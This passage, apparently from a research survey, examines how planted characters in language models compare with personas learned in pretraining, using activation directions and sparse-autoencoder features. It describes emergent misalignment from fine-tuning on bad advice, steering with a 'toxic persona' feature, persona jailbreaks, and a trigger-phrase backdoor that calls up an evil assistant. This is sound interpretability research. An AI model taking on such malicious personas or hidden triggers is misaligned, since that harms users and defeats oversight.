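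The directions also produced different kinds of evil. Steering OLMo with the direction from descriptions led to more cases in which Alex lashes out after a challenge to his ego. Steering with the direction from dialogues led to more harm in the name of a cause and very little sadism.

These numbers show roughly how close a match to expect. If a planted villain's direction had a cosine of 0.45 with the evil direction from descriptions, the two would be about as close as two natural versions of evil in the same base model, even though 0.45 looks mediocre by itself. Some of the distance between the natural versions could be noise, because few dialogues passed the filter. In that case, correcting for unreliable measurement would raise the cosines.

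The format of the reference should also match how researchers planted and tested the character. Synthetic documents often describe a character in the third person, while tests usually use chat. If the reference comes from descriptions and the planted character's activations come from dialogue, the difference in format alone could lower the cosine below 0.5. Extracting the natural direction in several formats would show how much of a mismatch is due to format.

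### Roles and the Assistant Axis

Evil and humour are traits that many characters share. Lu and colleagues came closer to measuring characters themselves in their work on the Assistant Axis, which used 275 roles. For each role, they generated 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model fully took on the role, showed some of its attributes while still calling itself an AI, or did neither. They made separate vectors for full and partial performances, so a role like robot could have two.

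They then used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of points varies most. A small number of axes account for 70% of the variation between roles: four in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The first axis is much the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are near one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans are near the other. The default Assistant is close to the extreme of the consultants' end, but near the middle of the other main axes. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's mean activation minus the mean of all fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first axis is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

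The other axes are less similar across models. In Gemma, the third axis separates solitary roles from sociable ones, and it has almost nothing in common with the third axis in Qwen or Llama. A researcher therefore can't use a map of personas from one model to judge a character implanted in another.

When the base version of Gemma processed the tuned version's answers, its first three axes had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the tuned model. The two models' vectors for the same role had cosines above 0.99. But a role vector is a mean activation, so it includes everything the roles have in common, and even two unrelated roles might have a high cosine. The 0.99 therefore isn't directly comparable to the 0.3 for early and late persona directions in OLMo, which are differences between two means.

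Lu and colleagues also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis from the tuned versions. They gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious calling. It also made the models more likely to continue "I would describe myself as" with words like "friendly" and "kind". They infer that the Assistant inherits much from helpful humans in the pretraining corpus and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

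Moskvoretskii and colleagues transferred directions from base models to post-trained ones, and Lu and colleagues transferred one the other way. Both transfers mostly worked, which is good evidence that pretraining and post-training share at least the broad structure of personas, but weaker evidence about any particular character. If a few axes capture most of the variation between 275 very different roles, they will probably capture a good part of any new character too, including one whose details the model had to learn from scratch. An implanted adviser who talks about bees could score much like other advisers on every main axis, because the interest in bees would be part of the remaining variation that those axes leave out.

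### The same trait in different characters

Researchers usually extract a trait direction while the model is acting as its default Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 paper, extracted directions for the same traits under prompts that assigned various other personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended substantially on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. Directions that differed more also steered the model differently and differed in how well they worked as probes.

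This seriously complicates the comparison with implanted characters. If an assertive lawyer and an assertive pirate have different directions for assertiveness, there is no single natural direction for an implanted character to match. An implanted character whose direction for assertiveness differs from the Assistant's may be varying in the same way natural characters do.

Gilg and colleagues found more in common between personas, though they studied preferences rather than traits. They had models choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to estimate the strength of the model's preference for each task, and trained a linear probe to predict these values from the model's activations. The probe's weights define a direction. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe they trained on the Assistant also predicted the preferences of six personas assigned by prompt. The strongest evidence came from an evil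 persona, whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. A probe that measured only the Assistant's preferences should have failed to predict the evil persona's, but this probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with them.

That correlation is modest, and the probes worked better on the personas they were trained on. Steering gave clearer results. Pushing one task up along the Assistant's direction and the other down moved the average chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to 95% across the six personas.

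Gilg and colleagues also tested characters created by fine-tuning. They applied a probe from the original model to the Llama 3.1 8B models that Maiya and colleagues had trained on constitutions. For all eleven characters compared, the probe predicted preferences better than assuming that the character shared the original model's preferences. But on the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe for the Assistant was almost useless for predicting the preferences of a fine-tuned sadist, and the reverse was also true. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a small model may have to represent its personas in a shared space, while a large one can keep them separate. The two experiments also differ in model family and character, so size is only one possible explanation.

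Beckmann and Butlin (2026), who also worked on the preference study, argue in *Where is the Mind?* that a model's judgments may themselves depend on the persona, rather than the persona only filtering how the model expresses them. They cite evidence similar to the preference results for a direction that separates true claims from false ones. If they are right, two characters can share a direction that gives opposite readings for the same input. In Gemma, harmful replies scored lower than harmless ones on the preference direction for the Assistant, and higher for the evil persona.

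A fairer test would compare a planted character with a range of natural ones. A researcher could extract an assertiveness vector under each of, say, 20 personas the model learned in pretraining, and measure how much the vectors differ. If the planted character's vector is no further from the others than they are from each other, the character resembles a natural persona in this respect. If the vector lies well outside their range, fine-tuning has probably done something unusual. None of these studies includes this test on a character planted through documents.

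### From traits to whole characters

Even a perfect set of trait directions would describe a character only indirectly. Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for 240 traits in addition to their role vectors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, including resourceful, curious and collaborative, using the difference-of-means method that Anthropic used for evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that they analyze only traits, and they leave it to future work to test whether their results hold for characters.

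Researchers could describe a character as a combination of traits, but the result depends on which traits they list. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compared three lists in three model families. Traits from two established personality frameworks, the Big Five and the Myers–Briggs types, gave nearly perpendicular vectors, while a more informal collection gave vectors that overlapped considerably. When vectors overlap, the same part of an implanted character can count towards several traits, so adding up the character's cosines with each trait would exaggerate the match. Removing the overlap mathematically made almost no difference to the behaviour the vectors produced. Features from a sparse autoencoder don't require a list drawn up in advance, though researchers still have to interpret them.

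The alternative is to apply the difference of means to the character directly. For Darwin, this would mean subtracting another speaker's average activation from Darwin's, and the resulting direction depends on which speaker is chosen. Subtracting the default Assistant's average leaves a vector that reflects being human, Victorian and English as well as what is specific to Darwin. Subtracting the average for other Victorian naturalists would remove most of those shared traits, but the remaining difference would be smaller and so harder to measure accurately.

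## Comparing the shift made by fine-tuning with a persona direction

To compare a planted character with a persona direction, researchers need a vector for what the planting changed. Most of them use the fine-tuning shift, the average difference between the two models' activations on the same text:

s = mean of F(x) − O(x)

Here O(x) is the original model's activation on passage x at one chosen layer, and F(x) is the fine-tuned model's. Two quantities relate the shift s to a persona direction v:

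cosine = s · v / (‖s‖ ‖v‖)

projection = s · v / ‖v‖ = ‖s‖ × cosine

The projection measures how far the model moved along the persona direction, and the cosine measures how closely the overall shift followed that direction. A shift of length 5 with a cosine of 0.6 has a projection of 3, and so does a shift of length 30 with a cosine of 0.1. If the persona direction represents evil, both models have moved equally far towards evil and may behave about equally badly, but 99% of the longer shift's squared length lies outside that direction. The projection is therefore more useful for predicting behaviour, and the cosine for investigating whether an implanted character consists mostly of representations the model already had.

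An average over many passages loses anything that changes from one passage to the next. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters for traits. A LoRA adapter's contribution to the model normally depends on the input. The researchers replaced it with its average at each weight matrix, and across 18 models this constant kept 88% of the adapter's effect on four traits. When they removed the constant and kept only the part that varies, 33% of the effect remained. The percentages add up to more than 100, so either part can produce some of the trait without the other.

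A single average thus summarizes a trait reasonably well, but it may misrepresent a character who is charming to strangers and cruel to subordinates, because averaging over both situations could cancel the contrast that makes the character distinctive.

### Same text, same layer

Suppose a researcher lets each model answer the questions and averages the activations over its own answers. A model fine-tuned to be Darwin will write about barnacles and finches where the original writes about something else, so the activations will differ partly because the words do. If y is the original model's answer and y′ the fine-tuned model's, the measured difference splits into two parts:

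F(y′) − O(y) = (F(y′) − O(y′)) + (O(y′) − O(y))

The term F(y′) − O(y′) is the difference between the models on identical text, which the fine-tuning shift is supposed to measure. The term O(y′) − O(y) involves only the original model and would be present even if fine-tuning had not changed how the model processes a sentence. It also tends to inflate the match between the shift and a persona direction, since most persona directions partly reflect wording too.

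Measuring the models on prompts alone avoids the problem. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning this way. It used both the average over all prompt tokens, which can dilute a signal, and the last prompt token, where the activations often contain the information most relevant to what the model will write next. However, a character may hardly show until the model starts responding. A researcher can get around this by writing a fixed set of answers and having both models read them, much as Nadaf did with descriptions of a reckless and a careful speaker.

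The researcher should also fix the layer before looking at the results. A model with 32 layers offers 32 cosines, and the highest will look better than a typical one even if the differences are noise. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a working draft about 134 fine-tuned personality traits, used layer 16, which its researchers had chosen in advance. At that layer, for 43 of the 134 traits, the shift from training the trait was closer to the shift from prompting the same trait than to the shift from prompting any other. At layer 24 the count was 68, according to the project's notes in *What the adapters do to activations*. Someone who picked the layer afterwards could have reported success for about half the traits instead of about a third.

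### How large a cosine arises by chance

In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 would be about three standard deviations from zero.

This baseline is very easy to beat, because activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. If the shifts from different fine-tunings all lay within the same 20 dimensions, unrelated shifts would have cosines with a standard deviation of 1/√20, or 0.22. The 134-trait study actually measured strong concentration, with the five main directions of the prompted shifts containing 41% of the variance in the trained shifts, compared with 0.2% for five random directions. Almost any vector related to personality will therefore look significant compared with a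 random one. A fairer baseline is the cosine with a different trait's direction, or with the shift from an unrelated fine-tuning.

Searching many candidates also raises the highest cosine expected by chance. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trained a dictionary of features on the differences between Qwen2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The feature most responsible for the model's misalignment also had the highest cosines with persona directions, 0.171 for a toxic persona and 0.175 for a refusal persona. For a single random direction in this model, these values would be about ten standard deviations from zero. The best of 15,000 random directions would reach between 0.06 and 0.07, so the cosines are above chance even after accounting for the search. However, each persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the feature's squared length, and the feature is about equally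 close to both, so it does not specifically match either.

### What all the vectors have in common

The opposite error is to mistake something every vector contains for a match. Take two activations that share a component of length 10, and give each a trait component of length 2. If the trait components are perpendicular to the shared one and to each other, then

cosine = (10² + 0) / (10² + 2²) = 100 / 104 ≈ 0.96

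The cosine between the two vectors is 0.96, even though the traits have nothing in common. Subtracting the shared component from both vectors reduces the cosine to 0. If the traits were exact opposites, the cosine before subtraction would still be 96/104, or about 0.92.

Raw activations do have large shared components, because they come from the same model reading similar English text, and these components can raise the cosine similarity between them. This applies to a result in *Personality Vector*, by Sun, Baek and Kim (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues that expressed a high or low level of each Big Five trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Their "personality vector" is the resulting difference in the model's weights. In a separate analysis, they compared the fine-tuned models' activations on a personality questionnaire with those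 of the original model when prompted to have the same trait. The cosine similarity was above 0.90 at every layer. They concluded that pretrained models already represent the Big Five and that fine-tuning mostly highlights those representations.

The conclusion may be right, but the cosine of 0.90 is weak evidence for it, because Sun and colleagues compared the activations without subtracting the component they share. If that component had length 10, the trait components could be perpendicular and as long as 3.3, and the cosine would still be 0.90. The comparison needs a mismatched pair, such as a model fine-tuned to be extraverted and the original model prompted to be introverted. If their cosine were also 0.90, the figure would have nothing to do with extraversion. Sun and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with the original without a personality prompt, and the similarity fell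 steadily in deeper layers. This suggests the prompt brings the original closer to the fine-tuned models, though any personality prompt might produce some of that gain.

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that their personality vectors share a large component in the weights. When they subtracted a vector from the original model, scores fell for all five traits, whichever pole they subtracted. They had expected subtraction to produce the opposite trait. Subtracting the vector for low openness should have raised openness, but the score dropped from 4.24 to 3.44 on a five-point scale. Some of the answers included disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. Sun and colleagues suggest that every vector also contains general conversational habits, so subtracting any of them makes the model worse at talking like a person.

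*Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports a similar figure for prompting. At the layers most relevant to safety, activations from a persona given by system prompt had cosines of 0.83 to 0.92 with those from the same persona given by a few examples. Activations from steering towards that persona had cosines of 0.11 to 0.20 with the prompted ones. The high values could come largely from what the two kinds of prompt share, such as ordinary text in the context. The low values suggest that a steered model is a poor stand-in for a natural persona, since strong steering can push activations far from any that a prompt would produce.

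The fine-tuning shift subtracts the original model's activations, which removes what the text contributes. But shifts from different fine-tuning runs share a component, because any fine-tuning has effects unrelated to its content. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 24 traits and measured all the shifts on the same 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84. A common axis made up 52% of the typical shift's length, which by itself would give two otherwise unrelated shifts a cosine of about 0.27 (0.52 squared). After they removed this axis, traits with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed in their activations than random pairs.

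Researchers compute a persona direction by subtracting the activations for one pole of a trait from those for the opposite pole, but they compute a fine-tuning shift by subtracting the activations of the original model, which isn't at the opposite pole. A low cosine between a trait's shift and its persona direction could therefore come from this difference in construction, even if the trait has the same representation in both. Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting the average shift over many fine-tuned traits from the trait's shift, or by also training the opposite character and taking the difference between the two fine-tuned models.

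### Correcting for noise

Noise in the measured vectors lowers the cosine between them. A researcher estimates each vector from a limited number of passages, so each measured vector is the true one plus an error. In thousands of dimensions, the error is almost perpendicular to everything else, so it makes the vector longer while adding almost nothing to the dot product.

The size of this effect depends on each vector's reliability, which is the cosine one would expect between two independent measurements of the same vector. It equals the fraction of the measured vector's squared length that isn't noise. If the two vectors have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, then

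measured cosine = true cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

Psychologists have used the same correction for correlations between unreliable tests since Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904. For a measured cosine of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the corrected value is 0.6 / √0.56, or about 0.8. The correction raises the proportion of squared length that the vectors share from 36% to 64%, which could easily change a researcher's view of whether a planted character is mostly old or mostly new.

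Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the prompts in half, computing the vector from each half, and comparing the two. In the 134-trait study, the two halves had a median cosine of 0.96, and the full set of prompts should be slightly more reliable, at about 0.98. The correction would raise that study's main result only from 0.60 to 0.61, so noise from the choice of prompts can't explain why the cosine isn't closer to 1.

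A split-half figure usually overstates a vector's reliability. Both halves contain the part common to all the shifts, which is easy to measure precisely. If this part made up half of the squared length, a reliability of 0.96 for the whole vector would mean only 0.92 for the part specific to the trait. Splitting the questions also leaves out other sources of variation, such as the wording of the persona prompt or the random seed of the training run. And if the persona direction and the fine-tuning shift come from the same questions, their errors may be correlated, which raises the measured cosine instead of lowering it. A corrected value above 1 is a sign that one of the correction's assumptions has failed.

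### Shifts along trait directions and behaviour

The best-known use of these measurements is in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, where Chen and colleagues asked whether the fine-tuning shift predicts how a model will behave. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a range of datasets. Some deliberately demonstrated evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), while others contained mistakes of varying severity in subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. They measured each shift at the last token of the prompt, so that the original and fine-tuned models had read the same text, and then projected the shift onto the direction for each trait.

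The projections correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97, depending on the trait and model) with how much of the trait a judge found in the fine-tuned model's answers. A model that had moved further along the evil direction tended to give more evil answers, even if nobody had designed its training data to be evil. Fine-tuning therefore changes a model along directions that were extracted with prompts beforehand, and the size of the change correlates with the model's behaviour.

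Chen and colleagues also checked how well the direction for one trait predicts the expression of another, and found correlations from 0.34 to 0.86. A trait's own direction generally predicted it better, but a good part of the predictive power isn't specific to the trait. We would expect this if bad training data tends to make a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up at the same time.

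These correlations compare fine-tuned models with one another, so they don't measure how much of any shift lies along a persona direction. If every fine-tuning shift had a cosine of 0.1 with the evil direction, and longer shifts came with more evil behaviour, the correlation could be 0.97 even though 99% of each shift's squared length was orthogonal to that direction. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning affects the model's existing trait directions, but it doesn't establish that a trait acquired in fine-tuning consists of them. It also concerns only single traits, without a name or biography.

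Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, applied the method to something closer to an implanted character. GPT-5, instructed to be an evil assistant, wrote 6,000 answers to health questions, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on incorrect health advice without a malicious personality. The evil data moved the model further along the evil direction than the incorrect advice did, and data that caused larger shifts also led to more evil answers. Su and colleagues describe the relationship as consistent but give no correlation coefficient.

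They also made a version in which the evil assistant appears only after a short trigger phrase. In half of its 1,000 training examples, the phrase came before the question and the answer was malicious. The other half had the same questions without the phrase, and normal answers. The fine-tuned model's projection on the evil direction and its evil behaviour both rose sharply with the trigger, but stayed near their original levels without it.

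Whether there is a shift to measure here depends on how the character is tied to context. Ordinary questions alone would have shown almost no movement along the evil direction, so researchers should measure the shift on text that calls up the character and use the same text without the trigger as a control.

The projections in this study come from activations over the models' own answers, so they may partly reflect wording. Running the original model on the evil model's answers would show how much of the projection comes from the text. Wording may also partly explain why harmful requests that succeeded gave higher projections than ones the model refused. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Their "character" is also little more than one trait, since the instruction to GPT-5 asked only for malice, harm and a disregard for ethics.

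### Trained and prompted versions of 134 traits

The 134-trait study compares the directions themselves, on a larger scale. It is a draft dated 8 September 2026, and some experiments are unfinished. The researchers adapted Maiya and colleagues' method to Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide. For each of 134 adjectives, such as kind, anxious and disorganized, a teacher model wrote a constitution of 120 to 200 words. The teacher then answered a common set of 445 prompts twice, once with the trait and once as a character with the opposite trait. Preference training on these pairs produced one LoRA adapter for each adjective.

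The researchers gave the model a trait in two ways. They either put the constitution in the original model's system prompt or loaded the adapter and used no system prompt. In both cases, the model answered the same 64 questions. The researchers averaged the layer-16 activations over up to 96 tokens of each answer, then subtracted the average for the original model with no system prompt.

The trained and prompted shifts had an average cosine of 0.60 for the same trait, compared with 0.34 for different traits. The two kinds of shift were about the same size, with a median ratio of 1.01, so training typically moved the model 62% as far along the prompted direction as the prompt did.

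The relevant baseline for the cosine of 0.60 is 0.34, the figure for a trained trait and an unrelated prompted trait, rather than the roughly 0.02, positive or negative, expected of random vectors in this space. Training does reproduce something specific to the trait, since the matching prompt was the closest of all 134 for 43 traits, where chance would give one. On average the matching prompt ranked fifth, but many of the adjectives are near-synonyms (kind, warm, sympathetic), so the prompts ranked above it may describe nearly the same trait.

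Finding the cosine of the trait-specific parts requires subtracting the average shift from each vector first, so it can't be read from the gap between 0.60 and 0.34. *Adapter x constitution, 16 x 16* describes how the researchers learned this from their own mistake. They loaded each of 16 adapters with each of 16 constitutions and looked at 22 pairs with opposing traits, such as an anxious adapter with a prompt to be relaxed. On the raw vectors, the result was closer to the prompted trait in 16 of the 22 pairs, and they first concluded that prompts usually override training.

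But any two of the raw vectors had a cosine of about 0.8, because every prompt and every adapter moved the model partly in a common direction. After the researchers subtracted the common part, the prompt had the stronger effect in only 8 of 22 pairs. On average, the model moved half as far towards the prompted trait as it would have with the prompt alone, and about the same distance towards the trained one. The results varied a lot between pairs. The prompt to be organized had much more effect than the disorganized adapter, for example, but the prompt to be relaxed had much less effect than the anxious adapter.

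The researchers also combined adapters and constitutions for the same trait. On a scale where the prompt alone moves the model by 1.00 along the trait's own direction, the adapter alone moved it by 0.70, and the two together moved it by 1.18. Independent effects would add up to 1.70. This shortfall isn't specific evidence that training and prompting act on a shared representation with a limit, because combinations of unrelated traits also failed to add up. The difference between the actual shift and the simple sum was 62% of the actual shift's length for matching traits and 70% for traits from different Big Five factors, so matching traits were, if anything, closer to additive.

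Most of the shortfall appears only once the model is writing. On the tokens of the user's question, the effects of unrelated adapters and prompts were much closer to additive. Perhaps a short answer can express only so much anxiety, whatever the cause. Behavioural results are also mixed. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trained adapters for the Big Five in six models and found that they combine approximately additively, but in the 134-trait study, mixtures of trained directions typically differed from the additive prediction by about half its size.

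The more serious problem is that similar text could produce similar shifts. The researchers measured the model with the adapter and the model with the prompt on their own answers, and two anxious models will write similar things. When the researchers measured the shifts on the user's question, which is the same for both models, most of the match disappeared. The cosine for the same trait was only 0.18, compared with 0.115 for different traits, and the adapter moved the activations about a quarter as far as the prompt did.

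The match may still reflect more than vocabulary. A model that has just read a constitution probably represents some of it while reading the question, but a model with an adapter has no constitution in its context and may not need to represent its personality until it starts answering. The method notes, *Activation-space analyses*, acknowledge that the weak result on the user's tokens limits how much of the correspondence can be attributed to representation rather than to the generated text. Having both models read the same fixed set of answers would separate these explanations. The cosine would probably fall between 0.18 and 0.60, with a higher value giving more support to shared representation.

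In the study, the 40 main directions of the prompted shifts account for 64% of the variance in the trained shifts. This fits recombination of existing structure better than separate, new structure, at least for the larger part of the variance. The rest could be new structure or a side effect of the training. Training also seems to have an effect of its own. The researchers computed how similar every pair of traits was in the trained shifts, in the prompted shifts and in the adapters' weights. The pattern of similarities among the trained shifts correlated at 0.87 with the pattern among the weights and at 0.78 with the pattern among the prompted shifts.

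The training method also affected how similar the weight changes for opposite traits were. Weight changes for opposite poles of a Big Five factor had an average cosine of −0.08, compared with 0.24 for traits at the same pole. In a further stage of training, the model imitated transcripts of its own in-character reflections and conversations, and the weight changes from this stage had a cosine of 0.12 for opposite poles. Hunter and colleagues, who found no opposition between opposite traits, had also trained by imitation. The directions of the weight changes may therefore depend on whether researchers showed the model how the character would not behave.

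The setup also favors a match in all of these results. The teacher wrote each adapter's training answers from the same constitution that serves as the system prompt for the prompted shift. The adapter has in effect learned to imitate a model following that constitution, so some match with the prompted shift is almost guaranteed. The 64 questions also come from the 445 that the adapters trained on. The draft recommends independent constitutions and new questions as a stronger test.

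The reference direction should be even more independent when the comparison is with pretraining personas. A prompted trait in a finished chat model is only a stand-in for what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers could instead extract the direction from a base checkpoint, using descriptions that nobody consulted when writing the training data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* gives some reason to expect that such directions will still be meaningful after post-training. A cosine of 0.4 with such a direction, measured while both models processed the same text, would be more convincing than the draft's 0.60.

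## Comparing planted and pretrained characters through sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many directions without the researcher choosing them in advance. Researchers can then check which directions became more active after fine-tuning and what pretraining text activates them. A cosine doesn't show which parts of a character are old and which are new, because it compares the whole fine-tuning shift with one preselected direction. Sparse autoencoders have produced some of the most detailed evidence that fine-tuning reuses personas from pretraining. They are also biased towards that conclusion, because one trained on the original model has no directions for anything that fine-tuning added.

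### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the standard form, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns an activation h into a long list z, with one number for each feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the list:

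ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. If a sentence activates only a sarcasm feature at 4 and a cooking feature at 2, the reconstruction is four times the sarcasm direction plus twice the cooking direction, plus the constant b_dec. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. λ sets the balance between the two terms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of this idea to language models.

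As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the activity penalty rewards smaller values of z even when the same features are active, so the autoencoder underestimates those values. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features on each token. The survey also warns that a dictionary entry may not be a feature the model uses, which is why many papers call the entries "latents". Finding an entry that looks like a persona therefore doesn't establish that the model uses it.

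### From a change in activation to a cause

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure that later studies have adopted. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts, average each feature's activation over the tokens, and rank the features by how much this average is higher in the fine-tuned model. They then steer with the top features, adding each one to the original model to see if it produces the new behaviour and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model to see if the behaviour goes away. Finally, they read the pretraining passages that activate the successful features most strongly.

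The passages connect the fine-tuned model to its pretraining, but a feature can be active on them for a superficial reason, such as a word they all contain. Zhang, Wang and Su (*From Representations to Behaviors*, 2026) tested for this. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situations, looked for features that separated the two, then reworded everything and measured again. Their conscientiousness feature was active on 347 conscientious reactions and 31 careless ones before the rewording, and on 349 and 20 after it. The neuroticism feature was less robust, and its gap fell from 274 to 151. This check would be especially useful for a character planted through synthetic documents, which tend to repeat the same names and phrases.

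Steering experiments also need a control, because steering strongly enough in almost any direction changes a model's output. Danilov and colleagues steered a small Gemma model with 150 random directions, and 86 had effects consistent enough to pass the test they used for real features, though most of the effects fitted no clear category.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers. One set contained 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The others contained bad advice in eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each domain, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and, for each question, a correct answer, an obviously incorrect one and a subtly incorrect one.

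The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on 44 questions designed to elicit misaligned behaviour. All the incorrect datasets caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the GPT-4o base model on pretraining documents. The features therefore describe what the model represented before any post-training. The team applied the SAE to the post-trained model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and averaged each feature's increase in activation over nine misaligned models. Each feature's number is its rank by average increase.

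They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, then took the 40 with the strongest effect and adjusted the strength of each so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. This left the ten features that most strongly control misalignment. Feature 10, the "toxic persona", has the largest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produces answers in the style of a comically evil character. For example, the steered model's answer to a prompt offering one wish was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned models suppresses their misalignment.

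The pretraining passages that activate feature 10 most strongly are mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. In one, two wartime airmen joke about firing at mansions on a mountainside. The feature might just represent offensive content, so the researchers tested it on jailbreak prompts. Persona jailbreaks tell the model to become a character without limits, while others use different tricks, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. When one jailbreak of each kind is chosen at random, the persona jailbreak activates feature 10 more strongly 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the feature has to do with characters.

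Another experiment helps explain why fine-tuning would activate the feature. The researchers added feature 10 to the original model, without any training, and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each dataset. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and worsened on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice can therefore reduce its loss just by making this feature more active, as the selection hypothesis predicts.

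Six of the other nine features relate at least loosely to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for sarcasm in fiction. Obviously incorrect advice tends to activate the feature for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly incorrect advice tends to activate one for understatement. Steering with feature 10 makes the model recommend more illegal acts but doesn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature can reduce accuracy. No single feature reproduces the full pattern of misbehaviour of any fine-tuned model. These models seem to combine several personas or tones from pretraining, in proportions that depend on the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning may be better described as recombining them than as selecting one villain.

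Wang and colleagues chose the narrow set of bad advice used in training but did not specify this persona, which emerged from that training. They identified it afterwards by reading the passages that activated the features. This leaves room for interpretation, because a list of 1,000 features will usually contain some that fit a plausible story. Researchers who implant a character start with a written description, so they could predict which features should increase and then check. None of the misalignment studies could do this, and their results are only indirect evidence about characters that researchers design.

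The features found also depend on the prompts. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature came 58th, and two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. The original ranking also leaves out features that became less active. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some features associated with a helpful assistant counteract the misalignment. Researchers should therefore examine decreases in activity as well, since a character can differ from the Assistant by lacking something the Assistant has.

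Features can also reveal a persona that behavioural tests miss. Feature 10 increased when only 5% of the training data was bad, while measured misalignment was still 0%. The researchers also took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and retrained it on correct health advice. Misalignment nearly disappeared, but feature 10 stayed above its original level.

### Four open models and a million web pages

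GPT-4o and its pretraining data are private. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same domain. They then compared the two copies, which should mostly cancel out changes caused by the subject matter. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of test questions.

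Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure. The rest included features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal and for the assistant's identity decreased. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by reading feature descriptions, and around a fifth of these caused misalignment when added to the well-behaved copy.

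The strongest feature was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning of the same model. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the same lists. At each feature's best steering strength, the random features gave misaligned answers less than 0.3% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features.

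The 62% result shows that the feature is sufficient to produce misalignment, but not that fine-tuning works through it. Testing that requires subtracting the feature, and the two tests sometimes gave different results. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature, which produces megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three domains. But subtracting the features that most strongly caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. The size of a feature's increase also had no correlation with the effect of steering. A familiar persona feature that increases in a model with an implanted character may therefore be incidental to how the model produces that character.

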